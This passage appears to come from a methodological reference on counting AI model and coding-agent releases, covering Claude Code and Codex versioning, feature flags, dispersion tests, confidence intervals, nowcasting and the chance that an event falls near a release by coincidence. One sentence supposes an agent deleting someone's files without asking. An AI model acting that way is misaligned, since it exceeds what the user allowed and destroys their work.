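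This method fails for both coding agents. Claude Code was at 2.1.71 in March 2026 and had passed 2.1.300 by 21 October, so the method would count no new features in those seven months. Yet version 2.1.110 gave Claude a tool for sending notifications to a phone, and 2.1.111 dropped the permission prompt for some commands that only read files. OpenAI, by contrast, raises the second number in most stable Codex releases, and the first number is still zero.

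OpenAI also publishes pre-release builds called alphas. *Codex CLI Release Channels and Version Management* (Vaughan, 2026) compares the arrangement to the release channels of web browsers. Only stable versions get npm's "latest" tag, so an ordinary update installs a stable version, and users get an alpha only if they request it. Alphas still meet this reference's definition of a release, because anyone can install them, but far fewer people use them.

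The number of alphas depends partly on publishing policy. According to the mirrored code history in *Commit graph*, OpenAI began releasing alphas publicly on npm under an "alpha" tag in late September 2025. A time series of all npm versions would jump at that point even if programmers kept working at the same speed. As of 2 March 2026, 28 of the 30 Codex releases in changelogs-info's *Codex CLI* (2026) were pre-releases. In April, the same tracker's *Claude Code* (2026) page marked all 30 of its releases as stable.

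Alphas can also add a feature and remove it again within hours. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI released Codex 0.152.0, which no longer contained the identifier for o1, an old OpenAI model (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.152.0*, 2026). Six hours later an alpha of the next version restored it (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.153.0-alpha.2*, 2026), and fourteen hours after that another alpha removed it (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.153.0-alpha.4*, 2026). A program that searched these notes for added models would find one, although users of the stable versions gained no model.

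A stable version can also reverse a change made in an earlier one. OpenAI tried to fix a network problem in Codex 0.54.0 in November 2025, decided that it was the wrong fix and reversed it in 0.55.0, according to the warning at the top of *github openai/codex rust-v0.54.0*. A count of stable versions would still include both.

### Staged rollouts and feature flags

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a feature to some users first and to the rest later. Claude Code 2.1.111, released on 16 April 2026, introduced a tool for PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. Anthropic described the tool as "progressively rolling out" on Windows, and users could switch it on or off themselves. The changelog gives one date for the tool, but users who didn't change the setting got it on different days. The coding sheet would record first access and general availability separately for models, and it should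 do the same for tools, though developers rarely publish the date on which a rollout reached everyone.

A feature flag is a switch in the software that the developer can often control from its own servers. The code for a feature can be on a user's computer for weeks before the developer turns the feature on, and the developer can turn it off again without releasing a new version. Claude Code fetches its flags over the internet, but on 6 November Anthropic added a setting that stops this and leaves every flag at its built-in value. Two people with the same version can therefore have agents that behave differently.

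Flags and similar settings can also affect permissions. Claude can publish web pages, which Anthropic calls artifacts. Until 8 October 2026, users who had turned off telemetry (automatic usage reports) had to approve each time Claude read someone else's artifact or edited its data, while other users got fewer prompts. The update gave everyone the smaller set of prompts, so it loosened permissions only for users who had turned off telemetry.

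In Codex, users control many of the flags. Version 0.168.0 can make animated GIFs, but only if the user enables the `image_generation_animation` flag. This should count as a release under a first-access rule, because anybody can turn the feature on. A study of typical use might not count it until OpenAI turns it on by default.

Rollouts and feature flags can make a count of changelog entries too high or too low. A changelog can list features that most people don't have yet, and it may omit changes to flags on the developer's servers. Outsiders could detect some of these changes by running the same version on several accounts and comparing the tools and prompts that each account gets.

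### October 2025 and October 2026

The counts below use three totals: every published version, every stable version, and every stable version that adds a capability or changes a permission. A version belongs in the third total if its notes contain at least one of these changes:

1. It adds a model, or a new way to reach one.
2. It adds a tool or a place where the agent can act, or extends one to more customers.
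3. It changes what the agent may do without asking a person, or adds a setting that controls this.

Tightening a permission counts as much as loosening one. A bug fix that only restores the intended behaviour does not count.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all npm versions | About 19 | About 29 |
| Claude Code, stable versions in the changelog | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Code, versions that meet the rule | 8 to 12 | 16 or 17 |
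| Codex, all builds including alphas | About 80 | Roughly 60 to 110 |
| Codex, main stable versions | Up to 14 | 7 or 8 |
| Codex, versions that meet the rule | Not classified | 4 to 6 of the 9 from 27 October to 18 November |

The stable and classified totals for Claude Code come from reading each changelog entry. The npm figures are estimates from the growth in the registry's total. According to ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*, that total rose from 246 in September 2025 to 348 in March 2026, or about 19 a month. DepScope put it at 390 on 28 April, and it reached 472 by 24 July, a rate of about 29 a month. If Anthropic kept up that pace, a few October versions have no notes. The estimate for October 2025 is slightly below the changelog count because it averages over more than five months.

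Eight of the 20 versions in October 2025 clearly meet the rule. One added the plugin system on 9 October, and another added a sandbox on 20 October, which restricts the files and networks that Claude's commands can reach. Two more added Haiku 4.5, first for some users and three days later for Pro subscribers. Another four versions may or may not meet the rule. One of them "improved" the permission checks for some commands, but its entry doesn't show whether Claude would ask for permission more or less often. An entry for 21 October has no text.

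For October 2026, 16 versions meet the rule. A fix on 8 October is a possible seventeenth. Some instructions that administrators had written to block certain commands had failed to block them. The fix restored the intended behaviour, so the rule excludes it, but it may have changed what agents could do in practice more than some of the versions that count.

Most of the Codex totals are rougher. GitClear's *Codex* (2025) dates version 0.47.0 to 17 October 2025, and version 0.106.0 came out on 26 February 2026. That is an increase of 59 version numbers in 132 days, or about 14 a month if OpenAI used them all. Between 1 September and 29 October 2026, OpenAI went from 0.152.0 to 0.166.0, or seven to eight versions a month. beagleworks' *OpenAI Codex CHANGELOG Viewer* (2026) lists three versions in the first nine days of May, a rate between the other two.

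The figure of 80 for all builds is the average number of versions per month of the Codex SDK, a related package that lets other programs control the agent. For this package, ecosyste.ms lists 670 versions between 1 October 2025 and 18 June 2026. The range for October 2026 assumes seven to 14 alphas for each main version, as in the few cases where the alpha number is known.

Four of the nine stable Codex versions released between 27 October and 18 November clearly meet the rule. For example, version 0.166.0 added GPT-6.1 Terra, and 0.169.0 tightened the limits on what Codex can load in folders the user has not marked as trusted. OpenAI listed the second change under bug fixes, although it came with a new option for granting trust, so somebody who read only the "new features" would have missed it. At least two of the other versions, 0.167.1 and 0.169.1, have no description of what changed.

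The number of stable Claude Code versions rose by 30% in a year, while the number of main Codex versions fell by almost half. OpenAI appears to be putting more changes into fewer stable versions of Codex rather than slowing its work. GitHub numbers bug reports and proposed code changes in one sequence, and Releasebot copies those numbers with OpenAI's notes. Codex's sequence grew by about 60 a day between October 2025 and February 2026, and by about 170 a day between 29 October and 18 November 2026, though some of that growth is bug reports from users.

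Claude Code's versions have also become larger. One of the two dated 14 October 2026 lists more than 40 additions and changes, not counting the bug fixes, which the page collapses. The only version dated 14 October 2025 lists two fixes. AR counts 5,132 items in 385 versions, an average of 13, but versions differ so much that few are close to the average. The notes may also be longer because Anthropic now lists changes it used to leave out, so neither a version nor a listed change represents a constant amount of work.

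The starting date also affects the apparent trend. Claude Code had about 246 npm versions in its first seven months, or more than one a day, a faster rate than in mid-2026. A chart starting in October 2025 would show releases accelerating, while one starting in February 2025 would show them slowing and then recovering. The choice of date could therefore make the data seem to support or contradict Mollick's claim that the leading laboratories are shipping products faster.

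### The AI Agent Index

Catalogues of agents cover more products in less detail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the origins, design, capabilities and safety features of 30 prominent agents, based on public information and correspondence with their developers. Staufer and colleagues describe documentation across the field as inconsistent, which makes developments hard to track.

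The project's website, AI Agent Index, describes agent releases as "accelerating sharply". Its *Further Details* section supports this by reporting that 24 of the 30 agents came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. This is weak evidence of acceleration because an index of agents that were prominent in 2025 will mostly contain recent products, and a software product that had gone two years without a major update would probably not be prominent. The figure also combines launches with updates, and it covers both years in a single total, so it can't show a change from one period to the next. Agent releases may well have accelerated, but demonstrating this would require dated launches for a group of companies chosen in advance, including agents that have since disappeared.

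The Index is better suited to questions about what agents can do and what their developers disclose. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. By publication, only 23% had responded and four of the 30 had sent substantive comments, so most entries depend on what the companies had already made public. These launch dates are probably accurate because companies announce launches. A history of updates would be much less complete, and an annual index could not keep up with a product that changes almost daily.

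### How unusual is a daily update?

Frequent releases are normal in ordinary software. Small updates are easier to test and undo than large ones, and many programs install them automatically. Anthropic's library for calling Claude from the programming language TypeScript does little more than pass requests back and forth. releasealert.dev's *anthropics/anthropic-sdk-typescript* lists 303 releases of it from January 2023 to June 2026, or about one every four days. Claude Code averaged one every 1.3 days in AR's count, about three times as often. The library is an imperfect baseline because Anthropic has to update it whenever Claude's API gains a feature, but it shows that even simple software can have hundreds of releases.

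An agent's update is weak evidence that anything important happened that day. The 26 versions of Claude Code in October 2026 fall on 21 different days, so an unrelated event that month had about a two-in-three chance of falling on a release day. Counting only the 16 versions that meet the classification rule helps only partly, because they still fall on 15 different days.

For questions about timing, dating individual changes makes more sense than dating versions. The researcher should choose a change that could have caused the event in question before checking any dates. If an agent deleted someone's files in early October without asking, the switch to auto mode on 28 September would be worth investigating. The researcher would then need to know whether that person's copy had updated and which permission mode it was using, because the changelog lists only what Anthropic made available.

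## Turning release dates into a rate

Keenable counted 21 public language models in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Those numbers are large enough to show that releases sped up, but a laboratory with six releases in a year has no clear lead over one with five. Both conclusions depend on how much release counts vary by chance. Any figure for the latest weeks also depends on how many releases are still missing from the records.

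### Five ways to express a pace

Suppose a list has n releases in a period of T days, with dates t₁ to tₙ in order.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Count per period | n / T |
| Mean gap | (tₙ − t₁) / (n − 1) |
| Median gap | The middle value when the gaps are in order of size |
| Rolling rate, per year | Releases in the last w days × 365 / w |
| Doubling time | D × ln 2 / ln(r₂ / r₁), for rates r₁ and r₂ measured D days apart |

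When there are many releases, T / n is a good shortcut for the mean gap. Keenable's published gaps of 17.4, 6.6 and 4.3 days equal 365 divided by 21, 55 and 84, rounded to one decimal place.

With few releases, the shortcut and the full formula give different results. Anthropic's six launch days in 2025 span 273 days and have five gaps between them, so the mean gap is 55 days. The shortcut gives 365 / 6, or 61 days, which includes the weeks before the first launch and after the last.

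One long gap between releases affects the median less than the mean. For the first half of 2026, Segreto reports a mean gap of eight days between flagships and a median of seven. If releases fell at random, the median would be about 69% of the mean, or five and a half days. Flagship releases may therefore be slightly more regular than chance, but 22 gaps are too few to tell.

The average gap between releases also depends on whether it is taken over gaps or over days. If a laboratory has one gap of 10 days and one of 50, the mean gap is 30 days. But most days fall in the long gap, so a customer who checks on a random day will be in a gap that lasts 43 days on average. A similar problem arises in fitting a trend to capability scores with one data point per release. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that more frequent releases can then, by themselves, make progress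 look faster. As one check, Epoch interpolated between record-setting models to get a value for every day, and its main conclusions held.

A rolling rate is useful for charts, but it can change on a day with no release because an old one has dropped out of the window. SwiftAlerts uses a window of four quarters, and LM Market Cap uses one of 180 days. The longer window gives a steadier rate, but if a laboratory doubles its pace today, the rate won't show the full increase for a year. SwiftAlerts also plots cumulative totals, which can never fall. On that chart, a straight line means a constant pace and an upward bend means acceleration.

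A doubling time assumes steady exponential growth. Going from 21 releases to 84 in two years gives a doubling time of one year, but growth was far from steady. The doubling time was under nine months between 2023 and 2024, and about 20 months between 2024 and 2025. Keenable's 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026 suggest a doubling time of nearly five years. (This calculation uses an interval of nine and a half months, the time between the midpoints of 2025 and of those seven months, instead of a full year.) Extending the one-year doubling time would have given a forecast of 168 releases for 2026, while Keenable's annualized figure is 94.

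### Pooling laboratories

A pooled gap is the time between consecutive releases when all developers share one timeline. Rates add up, so the pooled mean gap comes from adding the reciprocals of the separate gaps:

pooled gap = 1 / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₖ)

If laboratories each release every 60 days, the pooled gap between releases is 30 days for two laboratories and 12 days for five. Adding three laboratories therefore cuts the pooled gap by 60%, even though no laboratory releases more often.

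Segreto's average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. He calls the near-daily stream of releases largely a composition effect, because more laboratories are now releasing models. That explains why the pooled gap is so much shorter than any single company's, but it can't explain all of the change, because individual companies also sped up. Between 2024 and the first half of 2026, the pooled rate rose by a factor of 3.6, while Anthropic's mean gap fell from 116 days to 29, a fourfold increase in rate, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35, a threefold increase.

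When the gaps are converted to yearly rates, the pooled rate rises from about 13 flagships a year to 46, and the combined rate for Anthropic and OpenAI rises from about 7 to 23. Those two companies therefore account for roughly half of the increase, and the other five laboratories on Segreto's list account for the rest. Some of the five may have been releasing their first flagships and others may have been speeding up, but the pooled gap does not separate these two effects.

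An analyst can separate acceleration from entry by fixing the roster to laboratories that were already releasing models at the start of the period. Acceleration is the sum of the changes in their release counts, and entry is the number of releases from newcomers. A laboratory that stops releasing models should stay on the roster with a count of zero. Using a list of today's leading laboratories instead will favour those that sped up.

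Forecasts also depend on whether laboratories are pooled or treated separately. Segreto's pooled trend reaches one flagship a day around 2029 or 2030. Anthropic's own trend reaches that rate in about 2031 and OpenAI's in 2033, while Google's never does if the gap between its releases keeps widening as it did in 2026. Segreto doubts even the slower projections because laboratories can switch only once from annual flagships to smaller, more frequent updates.

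### Do releases fall at random?

The simplest model of random timing is the Poisson model. It assumes that releases come one at a time, independently of each other, at a constant average rate. If the expected number in a period is μ, the probability of exactly k releases is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The variance of the count equals its mean. If 84 releases are expected in a year, the standard deviation is √84, or about nine, so a count of 75 or 93 the next year would not indicate a change in the rate.

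This model is worth trying on pooled data because many unrelated release timetables would look nearly random when combined on one calendar, even if every laboratory kept to its own regular timetable. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the timetables are unrelated.

Fisher's dispersion test checks whether the variance of the counts matches their mean. *A family of consistent normally distributed tests for Poissonity* (2021) gives the statistic as the sum of squared differences from the mean count, divided by the mean count. If the counts for m periods fit the Poisson model, the statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

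LM Market Cap lists these monthly totals from December 2025 to October 2026: 22, 10, 20, 21, 36, 13, 17, 34, 36, 59 and 34. The mean is 27.5 and the variance is 198, about seven times as large. Fisher's statistic is 72, and with 11 months, a value above 20.5 is enough to reject the Poisson model at the 5% level.

Some of the excess variance comes from growth over the year, since the test also rejects a rate that rises smoothly. After removing a straight-line trend, the variance is still about 4.3 times the predicted value. Same-day variants explain some of the rest. If every launch added three names to the catalogue, the variance of the total would be three times its mean even if launches were random. The test works better on launches, counting all of a developer's releases on the same day as one.

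Rivals' launches are not independent either. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). In the first week of September, Anthropic launched on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the rush was partly due to everyone returning from summer holidays. Conferences can also cluster launches. Google holds its main developer conference in May, and Epoch AI dates Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026.

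The September ledger lists ten launches by the five companies, with none from the 4th through the 20th. If ten launches fell on random days of a 30-day month, a gap of at least 17 days would occur about once in 500 months. The ledger covers September because it was unusually busy, so this figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence for clustering.

All ten launches also came between Monday and Thursday. Those weekdays made up 18 of the month's 30 days, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.6%. A weekday effect matters a great deal for daily counts, so an analyst using them should estimate a separate rate for each weekday. Monthly totals are barely affected because every month has a similar mix of days.

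*A family of consistent normally distributed tests for Poissonity* finds that the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test is about right with 20 periods, except when the mean count is small. Monthly totals for a single laboratory often average less than one, so the test is poorly suited to them. *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution* (Khurodze and Roberts, 2025) presents realistic cases in which general goodness-of-fit tests do much better. Release data could easily produce such a case. A company that spaces its launches evenly has too little variation for a Poisson model, but releasing several variants at once adds variation. The two effects could cancel out and leave a variance close to the mean.

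The usual remedy for excess variation is the negative binomial model, which lets the underlying rate differ from month to month. *Determinants of maternal morbidity during pregnancy in urban Bangladesh*, which uses the model for counts of pregnancy complications, gives its variance as μ + γμ². When γ is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson. For LM Market Cap's monthly counts, γ is about 0.23, a rough estimate because it uses only 11 months. The model should include a trend term so that ordinary growth doesn't inflate γ.

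### How certain is a fourfold increase?

The ratio of 84 releases to 21 is 4. To put an interval around it, treat the 105 releases as one group and ask what share fell in 2025. Under the Poisson model that share behaves like the result of 105 tosses of a biased coin. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, trace the idea to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski. For counts a and b over equal periods, it leads to a simple approximation:

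95% interval = (a / b) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here √(1/84 + 1/21) is 0.244. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.478, and e^0.478 is 1.61. The interval therefore runs from 4 / 1.61 to 4 × 1.61, or about 2.5 to 6.5.

An exact method avoids the approximation. *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) explains how to find confidence limits for the share and convert each limit p to a ratio with p / (1 − p). The share is 84/105, or 0.8, and its standard Clopper-Pearson limits of about 0.711 and 0.872 convert to ratios of about 2.5 and 6.8. Cousins and colleagues show that Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary, and find that a modification called mid-P works very well on average for ratios like this one.

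If the periods differ in length, the ratio should use rates. Keenable's 55 releases in the first 212 days of 2026 work out to 13% more per day than in 2025, with an interval from 20% fewer to 58% more. This is not evidence of either a further speed-up or a slowdown.

These intervals are too narrow if releases cluster. *Modelling count, bounded and skewed continuous outcomes in physical activity research* points out that ignoring excess variation makes standard errors too small. A quick correction is to multiply the standard error by the square root of the dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean.

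| Dispersion | Interval for 2025 against 2023 | Interval for 2025 against 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 to 7.9 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| 4.3 | 1.5 to 10.8 | 0.8 to 3.1 |

Nobody has published the dispersion of Keenable's list. LM Market Cap's 4.3 is probably too high for it, because that catalogue contains so many duplicates. Even so, the increase since 2023 holds in every row, though the increase from 2024 to 2025 does not hold at a dispersion of 2. The intervals don't allow for counting errors, such as a tracker recording recent models more completely than old ones.

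### Why six is not more than five

SwiftAlerts gives a rate of six releases a year for Anthropic and five for OpenAI. The ratio is 1.2, with an approximate interval of 0.37 to 3.9 and a wider exact interval of 0.31 to 5.0. So Anthropic's underlying pace could be several times OpenAI's or less than half of it.

Two laboratories with the same underlying rate of 5.5 releases a year would tie in only about one year in eight. In the other seven, one would rank above the other by chance. If one laboratory had five releases, another would need 14 or 15 to have a clear lead. A 20% difference would become clear only at roughly 210 releases against 255, which would take four decades at this pace.

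If the list is complete, Anthropic had more releases than the other company in the past year, six against five, and that comparison needs no interval because the counts are not samples. The interval applies to broader claims, such as that Anthropic is the faster company or will release more models next year. It also depends on the Poisson model. If both companies kept to strict timetables, one releasing every 61 days and the other every 73, a difference of one release could reflect a real difference in pace. But the gaps between Anthropic's Opus models have ranged from 42 to 111 days, so there is no evidence in the record of a timetable that strict.

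Changes within one company are just as uncertain when the counts are small. Mark Sullivan's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of a Fast Company article, reports that Anthropic went from one flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days from July to late September. OpenAI went from 46 days to 51. These figures are based on eight Anthropic models and six OpenAI models. OpenAI's change could come from one launch slipping by a week or two. Anthropic's is more suggestive but is still based on only about four releases in each period.

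Segreto puts Anthropic at 29 days and OpenAI at 35 for the same first half. His OpenAI figure differs from Sullivan's by 11 days, more than twice the change that Sullivan describes. Their Anthropic figures differ by 17 days, nearly as much as the 20-day change.

### The unfinished gap

The time since a laboratory's latest release is an interval between releases that hasn't ended yet. Leaving it out of the rate makes a laboratory that hasn't released anything for a while seem to release more often than it does.

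LM Market Cap lists nine entries for Meta in the 180 days to about 6 November 2026, with an average gap of 11 days. The entries run from 16 July to 15 October, which is 91 days and eight gaps, so the site evidently averages only the completed ones. By 6 November another 22 days had passed. If the rate is constant, the correct estimate includes them:

mean gap = (completed gaps + unfinished gap) / number of completed gaps

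That gives (91 + 22) / 8, or 14 days, for Meta's pace since its run of releases began. Dividing the whole window by the nine entries gives 20 days for its pace over the half-year, which is slower because the window includes the quiet weeks before 16 July.

If a laboratory releases nothing during a period, there are no gaps between releases to average, but we can still put an upper limit on its release rate. Under the Poisson model, zero releases in T days gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 / T releases per day. Ninety days without a release are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about one release a month.

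LM Market Cap also has a list headed "Quiet Streaks Worth Watching". Most such streaks are probably due to chance. A laboratory that releases models at random spends 14% of its time in a silence that has already lasted at least twice its average gap. With eight such laboratories, the chance that at least one is in such a silence on any given day is 69%. A long streak may also come from a missing entry. Segreto, like SwiftAlerts, left out Muse Spark and so reported a fifteen-month silence at Meta.

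Unfinished months need the same care. LM Market Cap listed eight releases for November 2026 when the month was about six days old. That is a rate of about 40 a month, higher than October's 34, although the raw count is much lower. With only eight releases, the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 79 a month, so the figure is almost useless for judging whether releases sped up or slowed down.

### Releases that the database doesn't have yet

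Reporting lag is a separate problem, in which releases have happened but are not yet all recorded. Epidemiologists deal with it constantly, because someone who falls ill on Monday may not enter the official figures until a week later, which makes the counts for the latest days too low. Estimating the eventual count from the partial one is called nowcasting. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* adapts an actuarial technique, the chain ladder, for this purpose.

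Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, describe a simple version. The estimate of the final count is:

final count = count so far / share of releases that normally appear by this age

In their example, four cases have arrived on a day when 40% normally would have, so the estimate is 4 / 0.40, or 10.

An analyst has to calculate the share from successive snapshots of the database. Suppose, for example, that the analyst saves a copy at the end of every quarter and finds that entries stop arriving after six months.

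| Quarter of release (invented) | In the snapshot at the quarter's end | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Q2 | 26 | 40 | 44 |
| Q3 | 24 | 35 | Not yet known |
| Q4 | 26 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The latest figures for the four quarters are 33, 44, 35 and 26, which looks like a slump. The correction takes three steps:

1. Over the first three months, the counts for Q1 to Q3 grew from 70 to 105, a factor of 1.5.
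2. Over the next three months, the counts for Q1 and Q2 grew from 70 to 77, a factor of 1.1.
3. Q3 still has the second factor to come, so its estimate is 35 × 1.1, or 38.5. Q4 has both to come, so its estimate is 26 × 1.5 × 1.1, or 42.9.

The corrected series is 33, 44, 38.5 and 42.9, which no longer shows the slump. In terms of the formula, a snapshot at the quarter's end normally contains 1 / 1.65, or 61%, of the eventual entries.

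Using the dates when entries first appeared is riskier if the analyst simply averages the delays seen so far. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) explains that this average is biased towards short delays, because recent events with long delays aren't in the data yet. The chain ladder avoids this bias by comparing only quarters that have reached the same age.

Johnson and colleagues measure the uncertainty by rerunning the method on past dates and comparing its estimates with the eventual counts. They assume a negative binomial distribution for the entries still to come. By default, their software uses a history three times as long as the longest delay. For a database where obscure models can take a year to appear, that would mean three years of regular snapshots. The AI Index offers only two editions. Its revision of the 2024 count from 61 to 98 provides a single growth factor,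 which Epoch's change of criteria may have distorted.

The method also assumes that delays stay the same over time. If a database's staff start searching weekly instead of monthly, the old factors will overcorrect. Staff also sometimes remove models, so the analyst should compare snapshots model by model and count additions and removals separately. A tracker may list a model when the developer announces it, before anyone else can use it, which produces a negative delay. Johnson and colleagues discuss negative delays in health data.

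### Reporting checklist

A published release rate should come with these details:

- the counting rule, and which of a model's dates the count uses
- the roster of laboratories and the date on which the analyst fixed it
- the first and last day of the period, and the date of the database snapshot
- the number of releases for each laboratory, and the number of launches after merging same-day variants
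- the formula for the mean gap, with the median beside it and the unfinished gap included
- the window length, for a rolling rate
- the two rates and the time between them, for a doubling time
- the variance divided by the mean, before and after removing any trend
- a 95% interval for every ratio or ranking, with the model behind it
- the raw count for recent periods next to any count corrected for lag, with the growth factors
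- the list of releases and dates, so that somebody else can apply a different rule

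## Release density since 2023 and the chance of coincidence

Suppose a factory caught fire on a random day in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. By Keenable's count of public language models, there was about an 80% chance that a major laboratory had released one within the past week. SwiftAlerts' much stricter counting rule gives about 28% for the year to mid-2026. Anyone who treats the timing of an outage or accident as evidence against a new AI system needs to know how often a random day falls soon after a release.

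### How much of the calendar releases cover

The coverage share is the share of days that fall within w days of a release, counting the release day as the first. A seven-day window that starts on a Monday therefore ends on the following Sunday.

An event is covered if at least one release came on the same day or on one of the w − 1 days before it. One release on a random day of the year misses all w of those days with probability 1 − w/365. If there are n releases and they are independent, the chance that they all miss is (1 − w/365)ⁿ. When w is small compared with a year, this is very close to exp(−nw/365), so:

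coverage share = 1 − exp(−nw/365)

For 84 releases and a seven-day window, nw/365 is 1.61 and exp(−1.61) is 0.20, so the share is 1 − 0.20, or 80%. Adding up the windows would give 588 days out of 365, because it counts overlapping days more than once. Counting the release day plus seven full days after it makes the window eight days long and raises the share to 84%.

With a list of actual dates, there is no need for the formula. The exact method is to take the union of the windows, which means marking every day that falls in any window and counting each marked day once. A spreadsheet can do this from the gaps between releases:

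covered days = sum of min(gap to the next release, w) + w for the last release

Windows that cross the start or end of the year need trimming.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Sixteen of those dates are in 2025, and their seven-day windows add up to 112 days. But some windows overlap. OpenAI's o3-mini came out one day after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, so their windows cover eight days instead of 14. Counting each overlapping day once leaves 89 days, or 24% of the year, compared with 26% from the formula.

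Clustering can make the difference much larger. If the 84 releases of 2025 had fallen on only 60 distinct dates, the formula would give 68% instead of 80%, and even less if those dates were bunched together. In the ledger for September 2026, ten launches fell on eight days at the start and end of the month. They covered 19 of the 30 days, or 63%, while the formula gives 90% for ten launches in a month.

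Regular spacing has the opposite effect. Fifty-five releases spread evenly over a year would come less than seven days apart and cover every day, but the formula gives 65%. The formula assumes roughly random dates, so the true share can be higher or lower.

### Coverage by year and counting rule

The table gives the number of releases and the share of days covered by seven-day windows. The share in the first row comes from the union of the windows. The other rows use the formula, with the length of the period for part-years.

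| Counting rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases, four laboratories (Andrews and Farboodi) | 6: 12% | 7: 12% | 16: 24% | – |
| Frontier and flagship models (SwiftAlerts) | – | – | – | 17 in the year to June: 28% |
| Flagships (Segreto) | 8 from March: 17% | 12: 21% | 24: 37% | 23 to June: 59% |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI) | – | About 24: 37% | – | – |
| Public language models (Keenable) | 21: 33% | 55: 65% | 84: 80% | 55 to July: 84% |
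| Notable models in Epoch's database | 119: 90% | 98: 85% | 95: 84% | – |
| Major-laboratory models in a test catalogue (Tunguz) | – | – | – | About 20 a month: 99% |
| Uploads to Hugging Face | Every day | Every day | Every day | Every day |

SwiftAlerts' figure of 17 is the sum of its yearly rates for five laboratories. Adding the Muse Spark release it missed would raise the share only to 29%.

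Coverage under Keenable's rule rose from 33% of days in 2023 to 80% in 2025. In 2025, coverage ranged from 24% to 100% of days, depending on the rule. Saying that an event happened "just after an AI release" therefore means very little without specifying the rule.

The lower shares for later years in the notable-model row may only reflect reporting lag. The row is useful mainly for showing that a fairly selective list can still cover most of the year.

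When a list is this long, a change in pace barely affects the coverage share. Keenable's daily rate was 13% higher in early 2026 than in 2025, but coverage rose by only four percentage points. At the 20 or so models a month in Tunguz's count, a modest change in pace would make even less difference. One agent product, Claude Code, averages a new version every 1.3 days, which alone gives a share above 99%.

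### What closeness in time is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability that the event falls inside a window if a release caused it, divided by the probability that it falls inside a window if no release did. The first probability cannot be more than 1, and the second is the coverage share:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / coverage share

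The highest possible ratio is therefore 1.25 at 80% coverage and about 3.6 at 28%. The odds after seeing the date are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI release caused an outage, then learns that the outage came within a week of one. The chance should rise to about 6% at 80% coverage and about 16% at 28%. Both figures assume that any outage caused by a release would happen within the week.

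If only half of release-caused outages happen that quickly, the ratios fall to about 1.1 and 2.3. They stay above 1 because the late outages can still occur in another release's window by chance.

An event that falls outside every window can be more informative than one that falls inside. If release-caused outages always follow within a week, a single outage on an uncovered day rules out every release on the list as its cause. If half of them take longer, an outage on an uncovered day halves the odds that a listed release caused it, whatever share of days the windows cover. But a crowded release calendar leaves few uncovered days.

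Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because people fall ill after vaccination for unrelated reasons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, calculate that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks by coincidence. Similarly, if 50 outages unrelated to AI had occurred in 2025, about 40 would have come within a week of a release on Keenable's list. A list of those 40 outages, even with correct dates, would not be evidence that the releases caused them.

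### Choices made after the event

The likelihood ratio assumes that the investigator fixed the list and the window before looking at the calendar. In practice, people usually start with an event and then look for a release near it, which gives them several chances to find a match.

Anthropic had six launch days in 2025, all more than two weeks apart, so its seven-day windows covered 42 days, or 12% of the year. An investigator who had named Anthropic in advance could get a likelihood ratio of up to 8.7 from a match. The table shows how this maximum changes if the investigator would also have accepted other matches. It assumes, for illustration, that four other laboratories had as many launch days as Anthropic and chose them independently.

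| What the investigator would have accepted | Chance of a match | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, within seven days | 12% | 8.7 |
| Any of five laboratories, within seven days | 46% | 2.2 |
| Any of five, within 14 days | 73% | 1.4 |
| Any of five, within 14 days or in the week before launch | 87% | 1.2 |

Each of these extensions is easy to justify afterwards. Customers may take two weeks to install a new model, and testers may have had it a week early. The report will probably mention only the laboratory and the window that produced the match, so readers will think the first row applies. Adding agent updates to the list of acceptable releases would make a match almost certain.

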